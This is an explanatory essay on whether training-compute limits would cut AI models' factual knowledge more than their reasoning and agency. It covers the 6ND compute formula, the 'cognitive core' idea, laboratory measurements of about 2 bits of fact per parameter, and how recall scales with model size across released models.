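# Does training compute limit what an AI model knows more than how it acts?

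## What does it mean to say that knowledge is the part of a model that takes compute?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It uses a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which developers set by running the network over enormous quantities of text. The arithmetic this takes is the model's *training compute*. Since about 2024, some prominent people in AI have argued that large models are large mainly because they memorise facts, and that a far smaller network would be enough to think a problem through.

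The idea matters to people who propose limits on training compute, who usually want to restrain dangerous abilities rather than knowledge of trivia. If the idea is right, a limit would produce models that know less about minor composers but plan, write programs and pursue goals almost as well as models trained without one.

### Parameters, tokens and training

The adjustable numbers are the network's *parameters*. The network passes its input through layers of simple processing units, and most parameters set the strength of a connection between two units. Text goes in and comes out as *tokens*, each usually a word or part of a word.

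In *pretraining*, the first and usually the longest stage of training, the network works through text taken largely from the internet. At each token it predicts the next one, and the training program then adjusts the parameters so that the actual next token would have been a little more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to a programmer's weblog (Willison, 2025).

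In *post-training*, developers then train the model further on examples of good answers or on people's ratings of its answers. They also use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This method suits mathematics and programming well because a computer can check the result. Another common technique is *distillation*, which means training a smaller or newer model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since the start of 2025, gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, and less from size alone.

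Quanta Magazine reports that there is no agreed definition of a "small" model, though recent small models have at most around 10 billion parameters. The largest models have a trillion or more.

A *dense* model uses every parameter to process every token. A *mixture-of-experts model* has many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so a model with 600 billion parameters might use 30 billion, called its active parameters, for any one token. The computation per token depends on the active parameters, but how much the model can store may depend on the total.

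### Counting the arithmetic

A simple formula links size to compute. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, derive it from the two halves of a training step. Computing a prediction (the forward pass) takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, in essence a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass) takes about twice as many, so four. That makes six operations per parameter per token, and over a whole training run:

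C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.

The European Commission's guidelines on its AI law give the example of a small model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens of text, as reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Its training compute is about 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹², or 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*. A run of that size uses more than 1,300 times as much compute as the small model.

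The formula is approximate because it leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts the model reads, but this hardly matters for most purposes. Erben and colleagues checked it on Llama 3.1 405B, a dense Meta model with 405 billion parameters. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP from a detailed calculation.

Two features of the formula matter for knowledge. First, it multiplies parameters by tokens, so a given amount of compute does not fix the size of the model. The 7.5 × 10²² FLOP in the Commission's example could also train a model ten times as large on a tenth as much text, or a one-billion-parameter model on 12.5 trillion tokens. Second, N counts only active parameters, the ones used for a given token. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, has 685 billion parameters in total to Llama's 405 billion, and both were trained on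 about the same amount of text. Yet by Willison's figures, DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million hours of chip time and Llama took 30.8 million. Much of that elevenfold difference comes from the parameters that DeepSeek-V3 leaves unused for any given token.

The 6ND formula covers one phase of training at a time, and post-training adds more compute. Reinforcement learning also uses compute that 6ND leaves out, because the model has to generate many attempts before it can learn from them. This takes about two operations per active parameter for each token generated. When a student model learns from a teacher model, the student's total excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

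### Knowledge, reasoning and agency in one task

Suppose users of a calendar program complain that birthdays show up a day early. An AI system receives the complaint and the program's source code, several hundred files it has never seen, and has to fix the bug.

SWE-bench, a widely used test of AI programming, consists of tasks like this from real open-source projects. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes the steps as interpreting the complaint, finding the relevant files, reasoning about the cause and making a small edit. The edit must pass the project's tests without breaking anything that worked before.

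An example of *factual knowledge* is that a certain library treats a bare date as midnight in Greenwich. Somebody chose this behavior, so the system can't deduce it and must either remember it or look it up. *Reasoning* means reaching an answer through several dependent steps. For example, the complaints all come from the Americas, and midnight in Greenwich is still the previous evening in New York, so the program must be converting birthdays to local time as if they were moments rather than dates. *Agency* is the pursuit of a goal over many steps. Here, the system searches the files, runs the program, sees that its first repair has broken the reminders, undoes it and tries somewhere else, all while keeping track of the original complaint.

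In practice, what a model knows and how it acts depend on each other. A model that remembers how a library behaves has less to work out, and one that doesn't can open the documentation if it realises that it should. But a model can have the relevant knowledge and still fail at the task, and *BenchChecker* (2026), a study of tests like SWE-bench, provides some evidence of this. Part of the study examines 30 cases in which models failed to fix a bug even though they had already seen the published fix. In 16 of them, the model did not find the faulty code, because users who report a bug seldom say where in the code it is. Thirty cases is a small sample, though, and a model does not necessarily remember a fix it has seen.

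### Where the idea comes from

Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Tesla, put forward an early version of this idea in a July 2024 post that Willison reproduces. Karpathy wrote that current models are so large because training is wasteful, with developers in effect asking them to memorise the internet. Doing better is difficult because examples of thinking in the training text are "entangled" with knowledge. Models would therefore have to get larger before they could get smaller, since it would take large ones to rewrite the text into something cleaner. A small model trained on the cleaner text would be very capable by the standards of the day, though it might do a little worse on exam questions because it would lack some knowledge of subjects such as chemistry.

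At a conference in San Francisco on 2 June 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a similar ideal, "a very tiny model that has superhuman reasoning capabilities", as quoted in BigDATAwire's *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025). It would run extremely fast, with a trillion tokens of text in view at once and access to every tool imaginable. Altman said it would then not matter whether the model itself held the relevant knowledge. He called using models as databases "sort of ridiculous" because they are slow, expensive and unreliable in that role. He also made clear that OpenAI was not about to release such a model.

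*A Technique of Pure Reason*, a forum post that appeared within days, argues that a model without stored facts should be much cheaper to train, because most of a model's parameters are thought to store facts and the number of parameters is the main factor in training cost. The post doesn't measure what share of the parameters store facts. It also concedes the main obstacle, that nobody yet knew how to train a capable model without it also memorising a great deal.

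The name that stuck was Karpathy's "cognitive core". In a post about personal computing on 27 June 2025, he described a race to build this core, a model of a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability" and would run all the time on everyone's own machine.

In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy said that pretraining does two unrelated things. It fills the network with knowledge and develops its ability to solve problems, for example by picking up a pattern from a few examples in its input. Karpathy would like to keep the problem-solving ability and remove much of the knowledge. He suspects that the knowledge does harm, because models fall back on it when a task is unlike anything common on the internet. The parameters retain only a "hazy recollection" of the training text, and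 a model does much better with a book chapter in its input than with its memory of the book.

Patel asked how big the core would have to be. Karpathy guessed about a billion parameters. He imagined that in twenty years people could have a productive conversation with a model of that size, and that it would know when it did not know a fact and look it up. Patel thought the figure was too high, if anything. He said an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters was already far better than the original GPT-4, which he put at more than a trillion, and that the trend toward smaller models might continue for a long time. Karpathy replied that you probably need "at least a billion knobs to do something interesting". He blamed the training text for the much larger size of today's models. He said that most of the internet is rubbish, that it takes a big network to compress it, and that most of that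 compression is "memory work instead of cognitive work".

Karpathy also conceded that the core would still need some basic knowledge, because a model that had to look everything up could not think in its head. He conceded too that the core would probably learn from a much better model rather than directly from the improved text.

All this is informed guesswork, and Karpathy presented it as such. Others, including Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, doubt that more knowledge can be fully separated from more intelligence. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026), which presents a reasoning model with three billion parameters, has since given the idea a more technical form. It hypothesizes that reasoning with checkable answers compresses into a small core, while broad knowledge depends on the size of the model.

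### The claim in five links

Karpathy and Altman were describing a product they would like to see, and neither was talking about limits on compute. Getting from their small model to a conclusion about limits takes an argument with five links:

1. Facts need parameters. A model that answers from memory has to hold each fact somewhere in its network, and a parameter can hold only so much (a few bits, on current measurements).
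2. Parameters need training compute. With the amount of text fixed, twice the active parameters means twice the FLOP.
3. Reasoning needs few parameters.
4. Agency needs few parameters.
5. So a limit on training compute bounds what a model knows more than how it acts.

Each link can fail while the others hold. If developers can add inactive parameters to a mixture-of-experts model with little extra compute, and those parameters store facts well, then a limit on compute might not restrict even knowledge very much. The same is true of facts that a system can look up with a search engine, because it doesn't have to remember them, even if remembering them may take parameters.

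A small network might be able to reason well in competition mathematics, where a problem states nearly everything needed to solve it, but not in medicine or law, where a good chain of thought draws on many specific facts. A small model that reasons well also does not necessarily act well. To fix the calendar program, a system has to notice that something looks unusual, which takes some familiarity with how such programs usually look, and it has to recover from its own mistakes dozens of steps into the job. Success on short problems is weak evidence that a model can do these things.

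The last link does not follow from the other four, which are about the number of parameters, whereas a limit would apply to compute. A model with few parameters takes little compute to train only if its training is short. Developers may get good reasoning out of a small network by training it on far more text than its size seems to call for, or by using a great deal of reinforcement learning. The small model may also have learned its skills from a large teacher model, as Karpathy expects. In that case, a limit strict enough to rule out the teacher could rule out the student too, unless a good enough teacher already exists.

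## How many bits of fact can one parameter hold?

Facts take up room in a network somewhat as files do on a disk, and both can be measured in bits. Storing the answer to a question with n equally likely answers takes log₂ n bits, so a choice between two answers takes one bit, a birth month about 3.6, and a choice among 1,000 towns about 10. To measure knowledge capacity, researchers train a network on facts whose total size in bits they know, work out how many of those bits it has learned, and divide by the number of parameters.

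### A limit from counting

Whatever its design, a model can't reliably hold more bits of random fact than its parameters have bits. Computers store each parameter as a number of fixed length, often 16 bits, so a model with a million such parameters is a file of 16 million bits. There are 2 to the power of 16 million possible files of that length. If there are more possible lists of random facts than possible files, at least two lists would lead to the same file, and the model would answer wrongly about at least one of them. With 8-bit parameters, the limit is 8 bits of knowledge per parameter, as Allen-Zhu and Li note in *Physics of Language Models* (2024).

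The argument covers only facts that can't be derived from other facts. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A network that has learned to multiply can produce that number without having stored it, and can use the same skill to answer any number of similar questions. Counting therefore sets a minimum size for a network that recites a random list, but no comparable minimum for one that calculates.

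Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, prove that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can memorise N labels with only about √N parameters, provided the inputs are distinct enough. A million labels would need about a thousand parameters. The theorem gets by with so few because it allows each parameter to be a very long number. A million random yes-or-no labels contain a million bits, so each of the thousand parameters would have to store about a thousand bits. The theorem therefore doesn't break the ceiling, since with 16-bit parameters the number needed still grows in proportion to the number of labels.

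According to Morris and colleagues, theorists worked out decades ago that a single-layer network can hold at most 2 bits per parameter, though training may not reach that limit. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) derives a newer result for a single layer with d² connections that has to match each of p inputs to its own target. The largest possible p satisfies p log p = d²/2. Picking one target out of p takes log p units of information, so the total again grows in proportion to the number of connections. No such formula exists for a full language model, which has many layers and learns by small adjustments, so its capacity has to be measured experimentally.

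### A million invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li use a program to generate biographies of invented people. It draws each person's name and attributes at random, then writes a six-sentence biography, picking each sentence from 50 templates and shuffling the order. The training data can therefore include the same person's birthday a thousand times without repeating a paragraph. Each biography counts as one exposure to the facts in it.

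The program draws from lists of known length, so the information in one person's attributes is easy to add up:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 (12 months × 28 days × 200 years) | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The biographies also mention the city where the person works, but this depends entirely on the employer and adds nothing.

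There are 400 × 400 × 1,000 = 160 million possible names, so picking one takes 27.3 bits. But the network only has to learn which names are on the list, not their order. If the list has a million names, a perfect model asked to start a new biography gives each of them a probability of one in a million, which leaves 19.9 bits of uncertainty. The model's knowledge of the list is the difference, about 7.3 bits per name. The total is then about 55 bits per person, or about 55 million bits for a million people.

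Next, Allen-Zhu and Li need to know how much of this a trained network has learned. They read it off the probabilities that the network assigns to the correct words. Before training, each of the 100 majors is equally likely, and the correct one takes 6.6 bits to specify. If the trained network gives the correct major a probability of one in ten, specifying it takes only 3.3 more bits, so the network has learned the other 3.3. Half-learned facts thus count for something. The same sum over all names and attributes gives the capacity ratio R:

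R = N × [(log₂ N₀ − L₁) + (log₂ S₀ − L₂)] / P

N is the number of people, N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes (about 2 × 10¹⁴) and P is the number of parameters. L₁ is the remaining uncertainty about a name, and L₂ is the remaining uncertainty about one person's attributes, both in bits and averaged over everyone. The formula leaves out words that carry no facts, such as the filler in a sentence about somebody's education.

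A single training run isn't enough to find the limit, because a large network trained on facts about few people will have a low R simply because it runs out of facts to learn. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), a later study in the same series, notes that the measurement therefore requires varying both the amount of data and the size of the model. Allen-Zhu and Li trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI design, with 1 million to 500 million parameters, on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people.

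After 1,000 exposures, the peak was consistently between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. Deep, narrow networks did about as well as shallow, wide ones. Even removing the blocks between the attention layers, where many researchers had thought facts were kept, made no real difference. With only 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter, and differences between designs appeared. The layout used in the Llama and Mistral models stored up to 1.3 times less than GPT-2.

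At 2 bits per parameter, storing the facts about the million people takes about 27 million parameters. A network of that size would be full, and full networks make mistakes. Networks recalled nearly everything only when they had to store no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, which means about 30 million parameters for a million people. With only 100 exposures to each fact, a network needs closer to 55 million.

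Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, have since rerun the test at almost exactly this size. They deliberately gave a network with 27.3 million parameters too much to learn: 1.12 million people, or 2.25 bits per parameter. It learned about 1.7 bits per parameter, a little less than in the original result. At that rate, a million people would take 32 million parameters.

A network can also store a fact without being able to use it. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their networks further on questions and answers about half of the people, then asked about the other half. The networks answered well, and only those at the edge of their capacity lost accuracy, by a factor of about 1.2. But this depended on having biographies with varied wording. When each person had just one fixed biography, the networks stored nearly as many bits but could use almost none of them to answer questions.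 Capacity in bits is therefore an upper limit on useful knowledge, which may be much smaller.

### Coarser numbers, more experts and worse text

Storing a parameter in 16 bits seems unnecessary if it holds only 2 bits of fact. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the parameters of their trained networks to 8 bits and lost almost no capacity. The networks therefore held a quarter of the theoretical maximum for 8-bit parameters, and no future training method could make such parameters hold more than four times as much. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

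The 0.7 figure reflects rounding after training more than the use of 4-bit numbers. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar rounded one of their own trained networks to 4 bits, four different methods left between 0.12 and 0.17 bits per parameter, much less than Allen-Zhu and Li had found. But when they trained the network in 4-bit numbers from the start, it held between 1.0 and 1.2 bits per parameter. That is up to 0.3 bits of fact per bit of storage, compared with 0.1 for the 16-bit network.

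Paudel and Sheshappanavar also trained networks in which most parameters could take only three values. These networks first gained knowledge and then, under a standard training schedule, appeared to lose most of it. At 25 million parameters, measured capacity was 11 times lower than in the 16-bit version, while perplexity, a common measure of how badly a model predicts text, was only 1.6 times higher. They leave open how much knowledge was lost, because a different way of counting stored bits showed no drop. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) describes a related gap in small released models, which still write rare words they can no longer define after their parameters are heavily rounded.

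If compute is the limit, the result on mixture-of-experts models probably matters more than any of this. Allen-Zhu and Li replaced part of each layer with 32 experts, so the network used only 8.8% of its parameters for any one token. Capacity per parameter, counting all of them, fell by a factor of only 1.3 after 1,000 exposures and 1.5 after 100. Starting from 2 bits, the 1,000-exposure result leaves about 1.5 bits per parameter in total, or roughly 17 bits per active parameter. Training compute depends on the active parameters, so in this test the network could store far more facts with little extra compute per token. The result stays within the ceiling from counting, since the inactive parameters are still in the file. The test used fairly small networks, and models today often have more than 32 experts.

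The quality of the text mattered more than the network's design. In another experiment, only one token in eight came from the useful biographies. The rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared less than once on average, so the network learned almost nothing about them. With 100 exposures to the useful facts, capacity for those facts fell 20-fold, from about 1 bit per parameter to about 0.05. With more repetition, the reduction from the original 1 bit shrank to a factor of 3 after 300 exposures and 1.3 after 1,000.

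Two variations suggest that junk does harm by continually giving the network new things to learn. When the junk consisted of the same thousand people over and over, it did no harm, presumably because the network soon learned them. And when Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of every useful biography, without explaining it to the network, the 20-fold loss shrank to 2-fold, and after 300 exposures it vanished. A web address at the top of each page might have the same effect in ordinary training text, by letting the network learn which sites are worth learning from. So how much a model of a given size knows depends heavily on how its developers prepare the text, which they can improve without adding parameters.

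### Why other measurements give other numbers

Morris and colleagues reach a higher figure, 3.6 bits per parameter, using data that contain no facts. Their training sequences consist of 64 tokens, each picked at random from a list of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704. A network can predict these sequences better than chance only by memorising them, so any reduction below 704 bits measures how much it has stored. They gave each network more sequences until the total number of bits stored stopped rising. The average was 3.5 bits per parameter for networks trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.8 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision added very little capacity.

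Their capacity figure comes from models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. They used their largest models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, to test a different prediction, about whether an outsider can tell that a given text was in the training data.

Longer training is one possible explanation for why random tokens give 3.6 bits per parameter and biographies only 2. Morris and colleagues trained every network for a million steps, with 2,048 sequences per step. About 36,000 sequences are enough to fill a network with 7 million parameters, so a run of that length repeats each sequence more than 50,000 times, compared with 1,000 exposures for the biographies. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) shows how much training length can matter. They trained one network of 2.2 million parameters on random tokens and measured 3.0 bits per parameter after 16,000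 steps, 3.6 after 64,000 and almost 4 after 256,000.

Training length can't be the whole explanation, however. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on random facts of the form "subject, relation, object" for up to 40,000 exposures. On their larger datasets, they still found only 2.0 to 2.2 bits per parameter.

Different definitions of "stored" probably account for some of the rest. Basareh and colleagues accept a network only if it gets every fact right, while Morris and colleagues add up partial knowledge in a network that has far more to learn than it can hold. The choice matters because a network can store more bits per parameter when it learns less of its material. In one series of runs, Tan and colleagues trained about half a million parameters on 800, 1,600 and then 3,200 random sequences. The parameters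 stored 98%, 93% and 54% of the sequences, or about 1.0, 1.9 and 2.2 bits per parameter.

The number of bits per parameter also depends on which parameters are counted. Basareh and colleagues' main finding, which they present as good news about capacity, is that the width of the network needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of facts. At their largest size, 49,920 facts, the core of the network had just 4,617 parameters. The facts amount to about 700,000 bits, or more than 150 bits for each of those parameters. By the counting argument, a parameter stored in 16 or even 32 bits can't hold that much. Most of the information is in the embedding table, which holds a separate row of numbers for every subject and object and makes up 99% of all the parameters. When Basareh and colleagues include the table, they get the familiar 2 bits per parameter.

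The lowest recent figure is 0.785 bits per parameter, from Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*. They trained two-layer networks with only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters to attach random labels to random inputs, using two common techniques that discourage memorising: dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and strong weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters toward zero. They needed the figure to study when networks move from memorising to following a rule. They report it as what their networks achieved and don't claim it is a limit. Their main experiments also offer a little evidence about rules. In modular division, where every answer is a whole number below some prime, the smallest networks that mastered the task, including unseen examples, were sometimes slightly smaller than a network would have to be to memorise the training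 examples.

Tan and colleagues were mainly interested in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of new parameters that developers train on top of a finished model while leaving the model itself unchanged. Adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter on the 2.2-million-parameter network, and 2.0 to 2.5 on two released models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The amount stored per parameter also depended on where the adapter was attached. Of two adapters with about 37,000 parameters, the one attached to the attention layers stored 2.0 bits per parameter and the one attached to the blocks between them stored 3.1. Prior learning in the frozen network hardly helped. Once Tan and colleagues allowed the scale of the network's output to adjust, an adapter on a network with random parameters stored slightly more than one on a trained network.

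They then trained the same adapter to add three-digit numbers, either by imitating correct answers or by reinforcement learning. At equal accuracy, the adapter trained by imitation stored about three times as much information about the training examples. When the training data contained two-digit secrets, it stored 92% of their bits, while the adapter trained by reinforcement learning stored none, because the model almost never guessed a secret and so was never rewarded for one. This supports part of the case for a small reasoning model, since it suggests that training on rewards can improve a skill while adding few new facts.

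| Study | What the network had to store | Parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Names and attributes of invented people | 1 million to 500 million | 2 after 1,000 exposures, 1 after 100 |
| Paudel and Sheshappanavar | The same, with more people than fit | 27.3 million | 1.7 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 100,000 to 20 million | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens | 2.2 million | 4.0 (adapters 2.0 to 3.4) |
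| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, all of them correctly | up to about 320,000 | 2.0 to 2.2 for the larger datasets |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 5,500 to 21,000 | 0.8 |

These results are closer than they look. Apart from the tiny networks of Song and Ye, every network trained at 16 or 32 bits of precision, on clean data and for long enough, stores between about 1.7 and 4 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which tries to infer the size of models of undisclosed size from the facts they recall, also uses a range of 2 to 4. For facts in particular, 2 is the better supported number.

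### From invented facts to real ones

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, used real facts from a table of 10 million companies, such as each company's founding date and legal representative. They counted whole facts instead of bits and defined capacity as the largest number of facts that a network could reproduce with about 95% accuracy. Capacity grew linearly with size. A line fitted to networks with at most 38 million parameters, excluding the embedding table, correctly predicted the capacity of one with 308 million. Capacity also grew with the number of passes through the data, but more and more slowly, and levelled off at around 1,000 passes. Below about 35 passes, the networks reproduced almost nothing accurately.

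The last result complicates any forecast based on 2 bits per parameter. In the experiments, every fact appears equally often, and often enough to be learned. In ordinary text, a few facts appear millions of times, while rare ones may appear only a handful of times in all of training. A model may fail to learn the rare facts because it sees them too few times, long before it runs out of parameters, and showing them more often takes more compute even if the model stays the same size. Basareh and colleagues also tested data in which some facts were much more common than others, and the required model size grew in much the same way. But even their rarest fact appeared once in every training step, so the model could see it tens of thousands of times.

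Real text also states the same fact in many ways. Rewording a fact seems to use little extra capacity. When Allen-Zhu and Li had a language model rewrite each biography 40 times, capacity barely changed. Learning a fact in reverse uses much more. Lu and colleagues trained networks to name a company's representative and to name the company given its representative, and the two sets of facts used as much capacity as unrelated facts would have. The same was true of facts that follow from other facts, such as the difference in longitude between two companies whose positions the network was also learning. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026), biographies and question-and-answer pairs about the same people competed for capacity in a network with 35 million parameters.

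This waste may come partly from training. Basareh and colleagues tested reversible facts and facts that follow from two others. Their networks needed no fewer parameters for either type than for unrelated facts when they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, but needed fewer for both when they tuned four more settings. Nobody has shown whether a large model trained on ordinary text could also store such facts in fewer parameters.

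In other ways, real facts should take fewer bits to store than invented ones. The biographies pair names and birthplaces at random, whereas a real person called Giovanni is more likely than most to come from Italy. Lu and colleagues found that their networks could predict some facts that weren't in their training data, and that the types of fact that were easiest to predict were also the easiest to memorise. A network needs to store only the part of a fact it can't predict, and nobody knows how many bits that is for real facts.

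Networks must also store facts alongside everything else they learn from text. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with web pages in place of random tokens. As they added text, the networks memorised more of it until they were full. After that, the networks memorised less of particular passages and got better at predicting text they had not seen. Commercial models are far past this point. An 8-billion-parameter model they mention takes up about 32 gigabytes and was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. Such a model is unlikely to use 2 bits per parameter for facts, so the laboratory figure is best read as a rough maximum for current methods. The largest network in these controlled experiments on facts had only about half a billion parameters, so finding out what released models recall requires testing those models.

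Estimates of how large a model must be to know "everything" differ widely. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain together. Lu and colleagues estimate that memorising Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. They put its size at 15 billion facts, which works out to about 67 parameters per fact.

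The trillion-parameter estimate is generous. Picking one answer out of a hundred million takes 27 bits. At the 1 bit per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li found for 100 exposures, 15 billion facts of that size would need about 400 billion parameters, and with 1,000 exposures about 200 billion. The estimate also comes from extending a straight line to a model some 2,000 times as large as any that Lu and colleagues trained. Still, most of the gap between 7 billion and a trillion comes from the two groups' different estimates of how much there is to know, not from how well parameters store facts. The 14 billion bits that a 7-billion-parameter model can hold would be less than one bit for each of Wikidata's 15 billion entries.

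## Do released models recall more facts only when they are larger?

In laboratory experiments, a network's capacity for facts grows in proportion to its number of parameters. Released models vary far more than those networks. Their developers train them on different text for different lengths of time, and seldom know how often a given fact appears in the training data. If size still predicts how much released models recall, the laboratory result probably applies to them too.

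Early studies suggested that recall depends on size. As *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* recounts, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer showed in 2020 that a model's size determines how much knowledge it can store during training. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that in BLOOM, a family of open models, accuracy on rare facts rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. But this relationship is easier to find within a single family, because its models usually share a training method and much of their training text.

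In a much larger study, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li of Pine AI put the same questions to 201 models from 27 developers. The main analysis uses 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

### Seven levels of obscurity

Li's test has 1,400 questions, 200 at each of seven levels. Six "landmark" models of increasing ability define the levels. A question belongs to level 3, for example, if the level-3 landmark answers it correctly and the level-2 landmark does not. No landmark can answer the questions at level 7.

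| Level | Landmark model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | What is the capital of Norway? |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | Who composed the Enigma Variations? |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | When was Hunan Normal University founded? |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | When was Lawrence Heritage State Park founded? |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | When was the town of Eliot, Maine, founded? |
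| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | When was the Museu da Misericórdia founded? |
| 7 | None | In what country is Tadekho Hill? |

Li had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, write some of the questions. About 82% of these fell into the two easiest levels, whatever difficulty Li asked for, presumably because a model can't write questions about facts it doesn't know. Most of the harder questions therefore come from Wikidata and computer scientists' publication records. A model asked about a computer scientist has to name the person's field and a paper, system, institution or co-author, because it could guess the field. Li also removed questions that a model could answer by calculation or by applying a rule.

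Li's method of choosing questions guaranteed some correlation between model size and score. Li kept questions that larger landmark models answered correctly and smaller ones didn't, and dropped about 15% of candidates because a smaller landmark model got them right and a larger one got them wrong. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, is a better check because its questions weren't selected this way. Only ten of the open models have published SimpleQA scores, but size accounts for 90% of the variation in those scores.

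### How closely recall follows size

On Li's own questions, a straight line fits the 93 models well:

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀ N

Here N is the number of parameters in billions. The line gives 24% for a model with 1 billion parameters, 40% for 10 billion, 56% for 100 billion and 72% for a trillion. Every tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points, and every doubling adds about 5. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.91). Li also left each model out of the fit in turn and estimated its size from its score. The typical estimate was off by a factor of about 1.5, and one in seven was off by a factor of more than 3.

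The 93 models exclude some that refuse to answer unusually often or whose recall seems to have suffered in post-training. In a larger set of 100 open models, which Li used for another analysis, R² is 0.82. Models of similar size can also score very differently. Qwen3-Next scored 56% and Hunyuan-A13B at most 37%, though both have 80 billion parameters in total. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scored 75%, while Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, with 300 billion, scored 54%. That gap is larger than the line predicts for a tenfold difference in size. Size is the best single predictor anyone has found, but other factors also matter.

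For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicts recall better than the number of active ones. Across 41 such models, Li reports an R² of 0.67 for total parameters and 0.41 for active parameters. This fits the laboratory finding that inactive parameters store facts almost as well as active ones. However, the contrast is weaker than these figures suggest, because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, which is too narrow a range to show a strong correlation. The two measures also differed little in accuracy in the first version of the analysis, where estimates of size were typically off by a factor of 1.69 with active parameters and 1.49 with total parameters.

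The distinction could matter a lot for Kimi K3, an open model described in *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier*. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only an estimated 50 billion for any one token. Li's line predicts 51% for a dense model with 50 billion parameters, which would need about as much compute per token as Kimi K3, and 79% for a dense model with 2.8 trillion. The second figure extends the line beyond the largest model Li tested.

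### Why recall grows with the logarithm of size

In the laboratory, capacity grows linearly with the number of parameters, but accuracy on Li's test grows only with the logarithm of that number. The two results are compatible because some facts are much more common than others.

Li's explanation starts from the long tail of rare facts in web text. A model learns the common facts first, and a larger model learns more of the rare ones. Suppose there are a billion facts, and the fact at rank r appears 1/r times as often as the most common one, a pattern known as Zipf's law. A model that knows the top million facts covers about 68% of all mentions of facts. A model with ten times the capacity knows the top 10 million and covers 78%, and one with a hundred times the capacity covers 89%. Each tenfold increase in capacity adds about 11 percentage points.

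The test's design has a similar effect. Each landmark of known size is 4 to 15 times as large as the one before, so a model has to be several times larger to master one more level. Each level counts for a seventh of the score.

A gain of 16 points can therefore mean ten times as many facts. Likewise, a model ten times smaller would score about 16 points lower on this test, but it would have room for only a tenth as many facts if capacity per parameter stayed the same. It would lose mostly rare facts, so scores on a test of common knowledge might barely change. Even models with a few billion parameters answer nearly all of Li's level-1 questions.

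The results also suggest that a fact's own frequency matters more than the fame of its subject. Thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened. Li compared questions about the names of places and institutions with questions about the years they were founded or opened. For subjects with articles in only a few language editions of Wikipedia, models did about equally well on both, at 30% for names and 26% for years. For the best-known subjects, they got 73% of names but only 47% of years.

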